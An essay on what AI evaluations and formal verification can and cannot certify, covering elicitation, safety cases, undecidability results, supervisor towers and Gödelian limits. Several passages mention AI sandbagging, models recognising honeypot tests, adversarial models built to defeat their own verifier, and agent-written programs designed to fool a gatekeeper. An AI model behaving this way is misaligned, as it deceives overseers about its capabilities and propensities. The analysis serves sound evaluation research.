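# What ever-stronger AI evaluations can settle, and which properties may stay uncertifiable

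## What it means for an evaluation to settle a question

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how well it performs, where it is vulnerable and what effects it may have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition. Some evaluations are benchmarks, standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs search for weaknesses as an attacker would. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when deciding whether to release a model.

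Every evaluation has an evaluator, which does the judging, and an examinee, the AI system being judged. The evaluator can be a test suite with its scoring rule, a human expert, an AI model acting as judge, or a program that verifies code. Whether a strong enough evaluator could answer any question about any examinee depends on what counts as an answer and what "strong" means.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

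A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a test server. The test shows whether the model is capable of getting in, but whether it would attack a server without being asked is a question of propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that demonstrating a capability is little evidence of a propensity.

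Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes luck, since a program that picks every word at random will, very rarely, print a working attack. Success must also not be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the right answer is no evidence that the model can add. A model can also fail at a task it is capable of, just as an expert on vases can misidentify one in a badly lit room.

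Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to show its best performance. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the usual means: careful prompting, fine-tuning (further training on the kind of task in question) and tools. The assessors gave the developer half marks on this point because it had not shown that its effort would match a real attacker's. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about a testing configuration only.

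Now let the model make ten attempts on the test server and fail all ten. Strictly, the evaluator has learned that this model, with this prompt and these tools, failed ten times. The failure could mean any of the following:

- The model lacks the skill.
- The model has the skill, but the prompt or the tools did not bring it out.
- The model declined to try in earnest, because its developer trained it to refuse requests for attacks.
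- The model underperformed deliberately. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have produced underperformance of this kind.
- Something incidental went wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) names unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of the answer. Ten attempts make a run of bad luck less likely, but they do nothing about an ambiguous instruction that the model read ten times.
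- The model got in by a route that the scoring rule did not recognise.
- The model cannot do this task but could damage real servers in some way that the task's designer never considered.

The Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said he would be "not very" confident that a model lacked a capability, even if a team had tried hard and failed to find it (Bowman and Schiefer, *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from the time of GPT-4). He thought eliciting a capability even fairly well was a large project and easy to get wrong.

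### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, generalize this difficulty into an asymmetry between success and failure. When a system completes a task, the evaluator has a lower bound on its capability, but a failure does not establish an upper bound, because no principled method shows that the elicitation was as good as it could be. Better tools or further training might later produce a success.

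A model can score low on an evaluation and still be highly capable at the task. In CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory). Project Naptime then built different scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around the model. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts. This is one model on one benchmark, so we can't infer from it how often evaluators miss so much.

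The asymmetry comes partly from the meaning of "can". According to Harding and Sharadin, most practitioners take "a model can do a task" to mean that it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Finding one such set therefore establishes that the model can do the task, while the claim that it cannot covers every set of conditions, including those nobody has thought of. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a version of the asymmetry for evaluators that see only behaviour.

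Both halves of the asymmetry need qualification. Barnett and Thiergart write that success "conclusively establishes" a capability, which is too strong if the model had memorised the answer or found a shortcut. They are themselves cautious about generalising from a lower bound. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but its score may not carry over to real attacks, which are not drawn from the set. Failure to find a capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a benchmark of feasible size can shift belief towards safety by a factor that a laboratory can state in advance, provided the harm occurs above a calculable rate. The dispute is over how strong the evidence from a clean result is, which depends largely on whether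 the evaluator had good reason to think the elicitation was adequate.

The missing upper bound matters because some safety cases depend on one. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. In some, developers accept that the system could cause serious harm and argue that controls prevent it. In others, they argue that the system is incapable of such harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example claiming that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, which is a very demanding upper bound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers of one inability case from Google DeepMind objected that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim was that the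 model lacked an internal capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks.

How high the upper bound must be depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart think that, for human misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. They could do this if, for example, they had a version of the model without safety training and the attackers had only monitored access. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit. The evaluators would therefore have to come close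 to the true limit of what it can do.

They also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast the capabilities of future models, cover threats nobody has imagined, or verify propensities. An evaluator can set up a "honeypot", a situation in which a system could apparently do harm unobserved. If the system misbehaves there, the evaluator has found a problem, but a system that behaves well may only have recognised the test.

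Their proposal in a companion paper is that developers should state what they are taking for granted. For existing models, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the system could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are good proxies, so that a system which fails the proxy would also fail at the real thing.
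3. The elicitation was adequate.

Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They must assume that they have covered future threats as well as present ones, that their tasks measure the precursors, that the dangerous capabilities require those precursors, and that their elicitation would reveal the precursors. They must also assume that the gap in computing effort between the precursors and the dangerous capabilities is wide enough for a test to fall within it, that they track everything that makes models more capable, and that they can forecast accurately from all of this. Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the justifications for these assumptions and regulators to halt development where the justifications are inadequate. In the server example, a developer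 could not conclude from ten failures that the model is "safe to release" without publicly defending at least the first three assumptions.

### Three claims about stronger evaluators

Certifying that a system has a property means establishing it with evidence that others can check. An evaluator is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. For example, suppose an evaluator certifies that a model cannot break into a test server if the model fails ten attempts. This evaluator is complete because a model that cannot break in will fail all ten, but it is unsound because a capable model with poor tools will also fail all ten. Soundness and completeness are useful only together, since an evaluator that never certifies anything is sound but useless.

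Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies these terms to a simple setting. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide which of them obey the rule "never open the safe". If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a procedure can check in finite time. Anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Opening the safe is therefore confirmable, meaning that some procedure eventually outputs yes for every program that opens the safe and never for one that doesn't, though it may run forever on programs that don't. "Opens the safe within a million steps" is decidable, a stronger condition which requires a procedure that always stops with the correct yes or no.

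Suppose that evaluators come in levels, each stronger than the one before. Three claims are then easy to confuse:

1. For every question, some level of evaluator settles it.
2. A single level of evaluator settles every question.
3. There is a question that no level settles.

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa, and the third denies the first. The most common mistake is to refute the second claim and conclude the third. Even if no single evaluator can answer every question, each question may still be answerable by some evaluator.

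The gatekeeper's problem illustrates all this. Let the evaluator at level *n* run a program for *n* steps and watch whether it opens the safe. Every program that opens the safe is caught at some level, but no single level catches them all, because for any *n* some programs take more than *n* steps to open it. For these programs the first claim holds and the second fails. If a program never opens the safe, the evaluator can't settle the question at any level by watching, because it can't rule out that the program will open the safe at the next step, so the third claim holds.

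Even so, the third claim is relative to the series of evaluators. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but no run, however long, can show that none exists. A proof of the conjecture would show this, but evaluators that only run the program for longer would not produce one.

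An evaluator settles a question only if its method is sound across a range of systems and leaves evidence that others can check. A correct answer is not enough, because on any yes-or-no question about a single system, either an evaluator that always says yes or one that always says no will be correct.

### What "stronger" can mean

One evaluator can be stronger than another in several ways. It can have more computing power. Theorists take this to the limit with an oracle, an imagined device that answers a question no program can answer. It can watch a program or a model for longer. It can also use more test cases, which reduces the effect of luck and makes rare failures easier to catch.

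A stronger evaluator can also tell apart things that a coarser one would run together. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) concerns benchmarks on which many models score so near the top that the scores hardly separate them. The test transcripts still contained information about capability, in some domains in the model's reasoning and tool use. The evaluator learned more by reading them closely, without adding any questions. As Mahran observes, harder questions by themselves put pressure on the examinee but do not make the judge more discerning.

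Lastly, an evaluator with more access to the system can fine-tune the model on examples of the task, or use interpretability methods, which examine the model's internal workings. Bowman and Schiefer saw promise and problems in both. A model fine-tuned on too many examples may only repeat what it has just learned, while too few may leave a latent skill hidden. They thought interpretability was, at the time, nowhere near good enough to declare a system safe.

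More of one kind of strength cannot always make up for a lack of another. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the whole program and take unlimited time, but it still cannot certify every safe program because its limits are computational. Mahran considers an examinee that imitates a weaker one exactly. An evaluator that sees only behaviour cannot tell the two apart, even with more computing power, because it lacks the necessary information.

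So it may not be possible to rank all evaluators from weakest to strongest. For example, one grader for the test server might run the model's attack code and see whether it works, but be unable to follow the model's reasoning, while another might read the reasoning and see whether the model understood the flaw, but be unable to run code. Each can distinguish cases that the other cannot, so neither is stronger overall. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, in which some pairs cannot be compared, a partial order. Mahran models evaluators' ability to distinguish cases in this way, and expects it to be the exception for evaluators to form a sequence in which each is better than the last in every respect. The two graders could still pool their observations, and together they would distinguish every case that either could distinguish alone. Evaluators can therefore get stronger without following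 a single sequence of levels, so the three claims have to specify which kind of strength is supposed to increase.

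## What unlimited computing power would let an evaluator decide

Computing power is the easiest kind of evaluator strength to take to its limit. Suppose the evaluator has the examinee's complete code and no limit on computing time or memory. Mathematicians began working out in the 1930s what such an evaluator could decide about programs, and several recent papers apply their results to AI safety.

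### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. An evaluator can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program gives the correct answer in every case.

Suppose some program D could correctly determine whether any given program stops on any given input. Every program has a code number, so a programmer could write a program G that takes a number *n* and uses D to find out whether program number *n* stops when its input is *n*. G then runs forever if D's answer is yes and stops if D's answer is no. When G is given its own number as input, it does the opposite of what D's answer says it will do. D's answer is therefore wrong, so D cannot exist.

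It follows that running forever is not even confirmable. If some procedure eventually output yes for exactly the programs that run forever, an evaluator could alternate between running that procedure and simulating the program. One of the two would eventually give an answer, so the halting problem would be decidable, which it is not.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything an evaluator might want to know about a program's behaviour. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let *q* be a program that has it. For any machine M and input *w*, we can write a new program that simulates M on *w* and, if the simulation halts, behaves exactly like *q*. The new program has the property if M halts on *w* and lacks it otherwise, so a procedure that decided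 the property would also decide the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it. Translating one question into another in this way is called a reduction.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI models. They assume a judge function that takes a model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call a model aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. No verifier can decide this for all models, because an adversarial model could run the verifier on its own code and then produce an unacceptable output exactly when the verifier approves the model.

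Rice's theorem does not cover every question about a program. For example, it does not cover the length of the code, which is easy to measure. Melo and colleagues also list whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state. Two programs with identical outputs can pass through different internal states, so Rice's theorem does not cover this question either, and it needs its own proof.

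### Three rules for a gatekeeper

Rice's theorem treats all undecidable properties alike. Pérez-Acle, whose November 2026 paper is an unreviewed preprint built on classical results, separates them by asking which side of a rule an evaluator can confirm. He considers three rules that the gatekeeper might have to enforce:

- Safety: the program never opens the safe. For every number of steps *t*, it has not opened the safe within *t* steps.
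- Confidentiality: the program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values. The complete sequence must be the same for both secrets. Differences in timing do not count.
- Response: for every input *n*, there is some number of steps *t* within which the program answers.

A gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the safety rule, but it cannot confirm compliance in every case. Given any machine M and input *w*, consider a program that simulates M on *w* and opens the safe if the simulation halts. This program is safe exactly when M runs forever on *w*. A gatekeeper that could confirm the safety of every safe program could therefore confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, which no procedure can do.

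The Goldbach program from the previous section is a special case, in which M is the search for an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps, and it tested every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe. He also ran a control program that opens the safe if it finds a square number of at least one million. That program failed the test at step 1,001, so the test does catch violations that occur within the steps it runs.

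For confidentiality, neither compliance nor violations are confirmable. A program that simulates M on *w* and publishes its secret if the simulation halts keeps the secret exactly when M runs forever, so compliance is not confirmable. A second program publishes 0 at once if its secret is 0, but waits for the simulation to halt before publishing 0 if its secret is 1. The sequences it publishes for the two secrets differ exactly when M runs forever, so violations are not confirmable either. A gatekeeper watching the second program sees one report containing a 0 and one blank report, and has no general way to tell whether the blank report will stay blank or is merely late.

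The response rule is just as hard. Suppose a program simulates M for *n* steps on input *n* and answers only if M has not yet halted. It obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever. A second program ignores its input and answers only once M halts, so it breaks the rule exactly when M runs forever.

The Collatz conjecture is a more natural example. It says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. A program that follows this sequence from its input and answers on reaching 1 obeys the response rule if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle's suggestion to substitute Collatz for Goldbach in the safety example doesn't quite work. A finite amount of checking would show that an even number refutes Goldbach's conjecture, but if a Collatz sequence grew forever, a simple search would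 never reach a point where it could stop and open the safe.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general test for rules about visible behaviour. Compliance can be confirmed exactly when a program can list finite records of events such that every compliant program matches at least one, and any program that matches one is compliant whatever it does later. "Calls the audit function on input 0" passes this test. "Never opens the safe" fails because the program might open it at the next step, and "answers every input" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs. He advises people who write rules for AI agents to require, where possible, something the program visibly does.

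He then shows how to find a safe program that a given set of rules misses. For any sound checking procedure whose code is *n* bits long, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the procedure would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe and the procedure would be unsound. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. Its length is *n* bits plus a constant. One could add this program to the list of safe ones by hand, but the enlarged procedure would miss another safe program.

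Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, another unreviewed preprint, claims a similar limit with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string *x* containing the input, the output and the policy. He proves that, for large enough *n*, a sound formal system whose proofs a program can list cannot prove any statement of the form "*x* is compliant and has complexity above *n*". If it could, a short program could search the proofs for the first such statement and print its *x*. That program would need only about log *n* bits to specify *n*, plus a constant number of bits, so *x* would have complexity below *n*, contradicting the statement.

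The theorem is correct, but it does not imply Hasan's conclusion that no formal verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity. The system cannot prove that the complexity is high, but it may easily prove compliance. Suppose the policy requires the output to repeat the input. A verifier can compare the two strings and certify every compliant interaction, even if the input is a million random bits. Hasan's suggested remedy, a proof of compliance attached to each output, also assumes that a fixed checker can certify these outputs one at a time.

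### Climbing the levels

The safety rule requires something checkable to hold for every *t*. The response rule requires that for every *n* there is a *t*, and the confidentiality rule has the same form, because every value published in one run must eventually appear at the same position in the other. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks properties by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. Safety is at the first level and the other two rules are at the second, and Pérez-Acle proves that none of them has a simpler description.

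The levels correspond to oracles. A halting oracle correctly answers whether any given program halts on any given input. To decide the safety rule, an evaluator can write a program that runs the examinee and halts only when the examinee opens the safe, then ask the oracle a single question, whether that program ever halts.

The halting oracle is not enough to decide the response rule. It can determine whether the examinee answers any single input, but there are infinitely many inputs. An evaluator could use the oracle to check them in turn and stop at the first one that never gets an answer. This search confirms any violation, which no ordinary program can do in general, but it never ends if the examinee satisfies the rule. A second oracle, which answers whether programs equipped with the first oracle halt, can determine whether the search ends and so decides the response rule. It decides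 confidentiality in the same way.

| Rule | Ordinary programs | With a halting oracle | With the second oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Only violations are confirmable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Never reveal the secret | Neither side is confirmable | Only violations are confirmable | Decidable |
| Always answer eventually | Neither side is confirmable | Only violations are confirmable | Decidable |

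No evaluator can decide the response rule using only the first oracle. Whether a program with a halting oracle runs forever is also a question of the form "for every … there is …", and any question of this form can be translated into whether some ordinary program always answers. An evaluator that decided the response rule with the first oracle could therefore decide the halting problem for programs equipped with that oracle, which is impossible with that oracle alone.

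Turing's argument shows that, for any oracle O, no program with access to O can decide which programs with access to O halt. Suppose such a program D existed. Let G be a program with access to O that takes a number *n*, runs D to find out whether program *n* halts on input *n*, and does the opposite. Given its own number, G halts if D outputs "doesn't halt" and runs forever if D outputs "halts", so D is wrong either way. Programs at each level therefore can't decide the halting problem for their own level, but programs at the next level can.

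Suppose we call ordinary programs level 0, programs with a halting oracle level 1, and so on. Some properties can't be decided at any finite level. One is whether everything an examinee prints is true, even if it prints only statements of arithmetic about whole numbers. For any level *k*, a statement of arithmetic can express that a particular level-*k* program halts on a particular input, and it is easy to write an examinee that prints only that statement. A level-*k* evaluator that could decide truthfulness for all examinees could therefore decide the halting problem for level-*k* programs, which no level-*k* program can do.

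Each single statement of arithmetic, however, contains only finitely many alternations of "for every" and "there is", so some finite level is high enough to decide it correctly. As with the gatekeeper who watches for *n* steps, each question can be answered at some level, but no single level is enough for all of them.

An oracle's verdict would still not certify a program. If the oracle answered that a program never opens the safe, someone without an oracle would have only that answer, with no proof to check.

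### Why better AI does not climb

Nobody can build a halting oracle out of programs, because the result would be a program that decides the halting problem. A trained neural network running on a computer is a program. So is an AI agent that writes and runs other programs, or a million such agents working together. However capable they are, all of them are at level 0. (This assumes, as computer scientists generally do, that no physical process can compute what a program cannot.)

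Random choices do not help either. Suppose an evaluator flips coins and classifies every program correctly with probability at least two thirds. Pérez-Acle shows how to replace it with an evaluator that flips no coins. The replacement works through the possible sequences of coin flips, for longer and longer runs, and tracks the share that leads to each verdict. Only the correct verdict ever reaches more than half, and it always does eventually.

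Better AI can nevertheless settle individual questions that no one had been able to answer. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is true if and only if a certain inequality holds for every positive whole number. As with Goldbach's conjecture, one can therefore write a program that is safe exactly if the hypothesis is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof was valid, proved the right statement and used no unproven assumptions.

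The proof is a certificate that moves the corresponding program from "unknown" to "safe", but finding it did not require a higher level of evaluator. A simple program that listed all possible Lean proofs in order of length would have reached this one eventually, though not in any realistic amount of time. Claude helped find it in about six weeks. Stronger AI can therefore make a large practical difference to which systems get certified, without changing which ones have certificates in a given proof system.

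A certificate is also only as useful as the statement it certifies. Before the checks were complete, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* that he considered Lean robust, but that one must make sure it is verifying the intended claim. Experts could compare the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis with a definition that mathematicians agree on, but there is no such definition for "this model will not cause serious harm".

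### Towers of AI supervisors

If no fixed checking program is adequate, a laboratory might use a second general AI system to supervise the first, a third to supervise the second, and so on. One recent argument, so far available only as an unreviewed preprint, is that such a tower meets the same undecidability at every level. It runs as follows:

1. To verify everything that a general system might do, a supervisor must be able to represent any computation, so it must itself be general.
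2. The supervisor also modifies itself, in a way that turns at least some compliant programs into non-compliant ones.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether such a modification preserves a given property.
4. Therefore no algorithm can certify that the supervisor will go on supervising correctly. Another supervisor on top would have the same problem, so every finite tower has an uncertified system at the top.

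This is partly right. A tower of programs is itself a program, so however tall it is, it stays at level 0 and cannot decide the halting problem. Adding supervisors will not give the laboratory a method that reaches the correct verdict on every possible program.

The stronger conclusion, that no tower can certify the particular system at the bottom, depends on premises that a laboratory can reject. It can reject the first because a supervisor does not have to be as general as the system it supervises. The argument for that premise is that a weaker supervisor sees only a limited part of the system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave elsewhere. This is true of a supervisor that only tests a fixed, finite set of inputs, but a supervisor can also read code and check proofs. If a program's code contains no instruction for opening the safe, and the program has no way to acquire one, it will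 not open the safe on any of infinitely many inputs, and a very simple checker can establish this. Similarly, Claude helped to find the Riemann proof, and much simpler programs checked it.

A supervisor also does not have to modify itself. A laboratory can freeze a proof checker, publish its code, and have other people write independent versions. The laboratory still has to trust something, such as the checker, the hardware or the axioms, but so does anyone who relies on a proof, and that alone does not make the proof doubtful.

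Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3, which rules out only an algorithm that works for every program. The supervisor in the tower is one particular program, and there may well be a proof that its next modification is harmless. A developer could allow only modifications that come with such a proof.

The treatment of self-modification contains another mistake. Under the argument's definition, a modification preserves a property if the program has the property both before and after, or neither before nor after. The argument's conclusion is that no algorithm can decide whether the next modification will keep a program compliant, even if the program is known to be compliant now. One of the argument's own examples is a counterexample. The property is answering every input, and the modification makes a program answer at most input 0. If the program is known to answer every input now, the modification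 always destroys the property. The undecidability in this example comes entirely from programs whose current status is unknown. The conclusion is true for some other modifications, but each needs its own proof.

The argument also relies on two results from logic. One step is that any framework containing Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can represent its own notion of proof and is therefore incomplete by Gödel's theorem. Gödel's theorem also requires that a program can list the framework's axioms, a condition the argument omits. For example, the set of all true statements of arithmetic contains Peano arithmetic and leaves no arithmetical question open, but no program can list it. The omission matters little because the frameworks that real verifiers use meet the condition.

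The other result, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is". No program can list all the sentences of this logic that are true in every finite structure. The theorem is stated correctly in the argument, but the conclusion drawn from it, that nobody can certify a safety property across all finite hardware configurations, does not follow. The theorem again rules out only a method that works for all sentences, and a particular sentence may still be easy to prove. For example, a short proof by induction shows that every non-empty finite queue has a last member, whatever its length.

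### What an evaluator can still guarantee

The undecidability theorems concern all programs in a general-purpose language. An evaluator usually examines only one system, or the programs that one AI agent writes, and these may be much easier to judge than the worst cases in the proofs.

Pérez-Acle tried to measure how much easier. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran each for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He also examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions within a small range of registers and constants. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence certified 98.2% of these for safety, without mistakes.

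However long the confidentiality test ran, it wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly failed 5,434 programs. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one report was longer than the other.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. When he built the self-referential program described above for each of four sound checkers, no checker certified the one built for it. The simulations support his conclusion for random programs, but he excluded programs whose true status none of his methods could establish, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. An AI agent also does not write random instructions. It might write long programs whose decisive step comes late or, if it were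 trying to deceive the gatekeeper, programs designed to defeat a particular test.

That program was safe, however, so a gatekeeper that refuses everything it cannot certify would have turned away a harmless program, which reduces its usefulness but not its safety. Pérez-Acle makes this precise with what he calls an admission theorem. The gatekeeper must admit the obligatory programs, must refuse the forbidden ones, and may do either with the rest. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both demands if and only if there is a decidable list that contains every obligatory program and no forbidden one. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable list is enough.

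Some systems already work this way. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, accepts small extension programs only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe, so it rejects some programs that are safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

How many safe programs such a list excludes depends on the obligations. On small finite models, for which the right answer is computable, Pérez-Acle used a very crude list that admits a model only if it contains no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A less crude list would admit more. But if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program in a general-purpose language, no suitable list exists, because it would have to be exactly the set of safe programs, which is not confirmable.

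Melo and colleagues propose that developers stop trying to verify arbitrary models and instead build systems from parts with proven properties, joined by operations that preserve those properties. Above all, the system should be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network meets this condition for a single output, since it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input has *L* bits, an evaluator could in principle run the judge function on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and decide whether the network is aligned. This is infeasible in practice, since 300 bits give more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it, and substituting a harmless default whenever an output fails.

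The filter guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but the developer must still write a judge that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main difficulty. In an earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also point out that a language model that always halts can become part of an agent that does not, if a program keeps feeding the model's output back to it. The judge may also have been written to assess single outputs and not what the agent does over many steps. They propose forcing the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They add that guaranteed halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

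Even this requires more than halting on every input. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that, on input *n*, outputs 1 if a machine M has halted within *n* steps and 0 otherwise. The program always halts, but no evaluator can decide for every M whether it always outputs 0, because that would require deciding whether M runs forever. The possible inputs, including everything an agent might read or receive while it works, must also be finite in number. If both running time and inputs are limited, every rule considered here becomes decidable, but an evaluator that must be right about every program may need roughly as much computation as running the program to its limit.

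## What logicians found when they kept adding stronger axioms

A proof can settle some questions that running a program cannot, however long it runs, so an evaluator could also become stronger by adopting stronger axioms. Since the 1930s, logicians have studied what happens when you take a system of axioms, find a question it leaves open, add an axiom that answers the question, and repeat.

### Gödel's theorems and the obvious repair

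Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 apply to any system that is consistent (it proves no contradiction), contains some basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. The first theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser later gave it, is that there is always some statement the system can neither prove nor refute. The second is that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

The halting problem gives a quick way to see the first theorem. Suppose a consistent system proved "P never halts" for every program P that never halts. Searching through its proofs would then identify every program that runs forever, which no procedure can do.

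This argument requires the system's proofs of "P never halts" to be correct, which consistency guarantees. If P did halt, the system could also prove that it halts by tracing the run, and would contradict itself. So a gatekeeper that requires a proof that a program never opens the safe is sound as long as its axioms are consistent. But a consistent system can still prove other false statements. By the second theorem, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA) gives a consistent system, which proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed.

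The consistency of a system is itself a claim that a program never halts, namely the program that searches all the system's proofs for a contradiction. Someone who trusts PA has good reason to believe that PA is consistent, and can add this as an axiom. The new system proves things that PA does not, but it cannot prove its own consistency, so the next step is to add that as well:

- T<sub>0</sub> is PA.
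- T<sub>*n*+1</sub> is T<sub>*n*</sub> plus the statement that T<sub>*n*</sub> is consistent.

The process can continue past the finite stages. Combining all their axioms gives a system called T<sub>ω</sub>, adding the statement that T<sub>ω</sub> is consistent gives T<sub>ω+1</sub>, and so on. Here ω is the first of the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers.

### Stages whose names contain the answer

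Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and called them ordinal logics. He proved that for every program that never halts, some version of stage ω+1 proves that it never halts. This seems to get around Gödel's theorem, at least for the safety rule.

The qualifier "some version" is needed because T<sub>ω</sub> has infinitely many axioms, and stating its consistency in arithmetic requires a finite description of them, such as a program that lists them. Many programs produce the same list, and they lead to different consistency statements. Turing's rules leave no real choice of description at the finite stages, so this first matters at ω.

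In a simplified version of the trick, we describe T<sub>ω</sub> by a program that lists the axioms of all the finite stages while also running P. If P ever halts, the program adds the axiom 0 = 1. Since P in fact never halts, the list contains exactly the right axioms. The next stage adds the statement that this list is consistent. But if P halted, the list would be inconsistent, because it would contain 0 = 1. So stage ω+1 proves in two lines that P never halts.

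Turing's own construction follows stricter rules but works on the same principle. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) explains that we can know such a description fits the intended axioms only if we already know that the statement we want to prove is true. Turing recognized this, and wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value" (quoted in Walsh, 2021, *On the hierarchy of natural theories*). His theorem shows that one could prove Fermat's last theorem at stage ω+1 if it is true, but accepting the description of that stage would amount to assuming Fermat's last theorem.

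No single version of stage ω+1 proves every true statement of this kind, because Gödel's theorem rules out a consistent system that does. Every program that never halts therefore has a stage that certifies it, but which stage depends on the program.

### Feferman's theorem and the choice of a path

Turing hoped that a similar sequence would prove every true statement of arithmetic, including those of the form "this program answers every input", so he used a stronger step than adding a consistency axiom. For each statement φ, the next stage adds the axiom "if the previous stage proves φ, then φ". Logicians call this step local reflection.

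It is still too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* outlines the reason. Let T* be PA plus every true statement that some program never halts. Every axiom that local reflection adds already follows from T*:

- If the previous stage does prove φ, and everything it proves follows from T*, then φ follows from T*, and so does the axiom.
- If the previous stage doesn't prove φ, then the search for a proof of φ never halts. T* includes this fact, which makes the axiom trivially true.

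An evaluator with a halting oracle could list everything that T* proves. If T* proved every true statement of the form "this program answers every input", the evaluator could use that list to confirm every program that obeys the response rule. A halting oracle is not enough to do that, so T* must fail to prove at least one true statement of this form.

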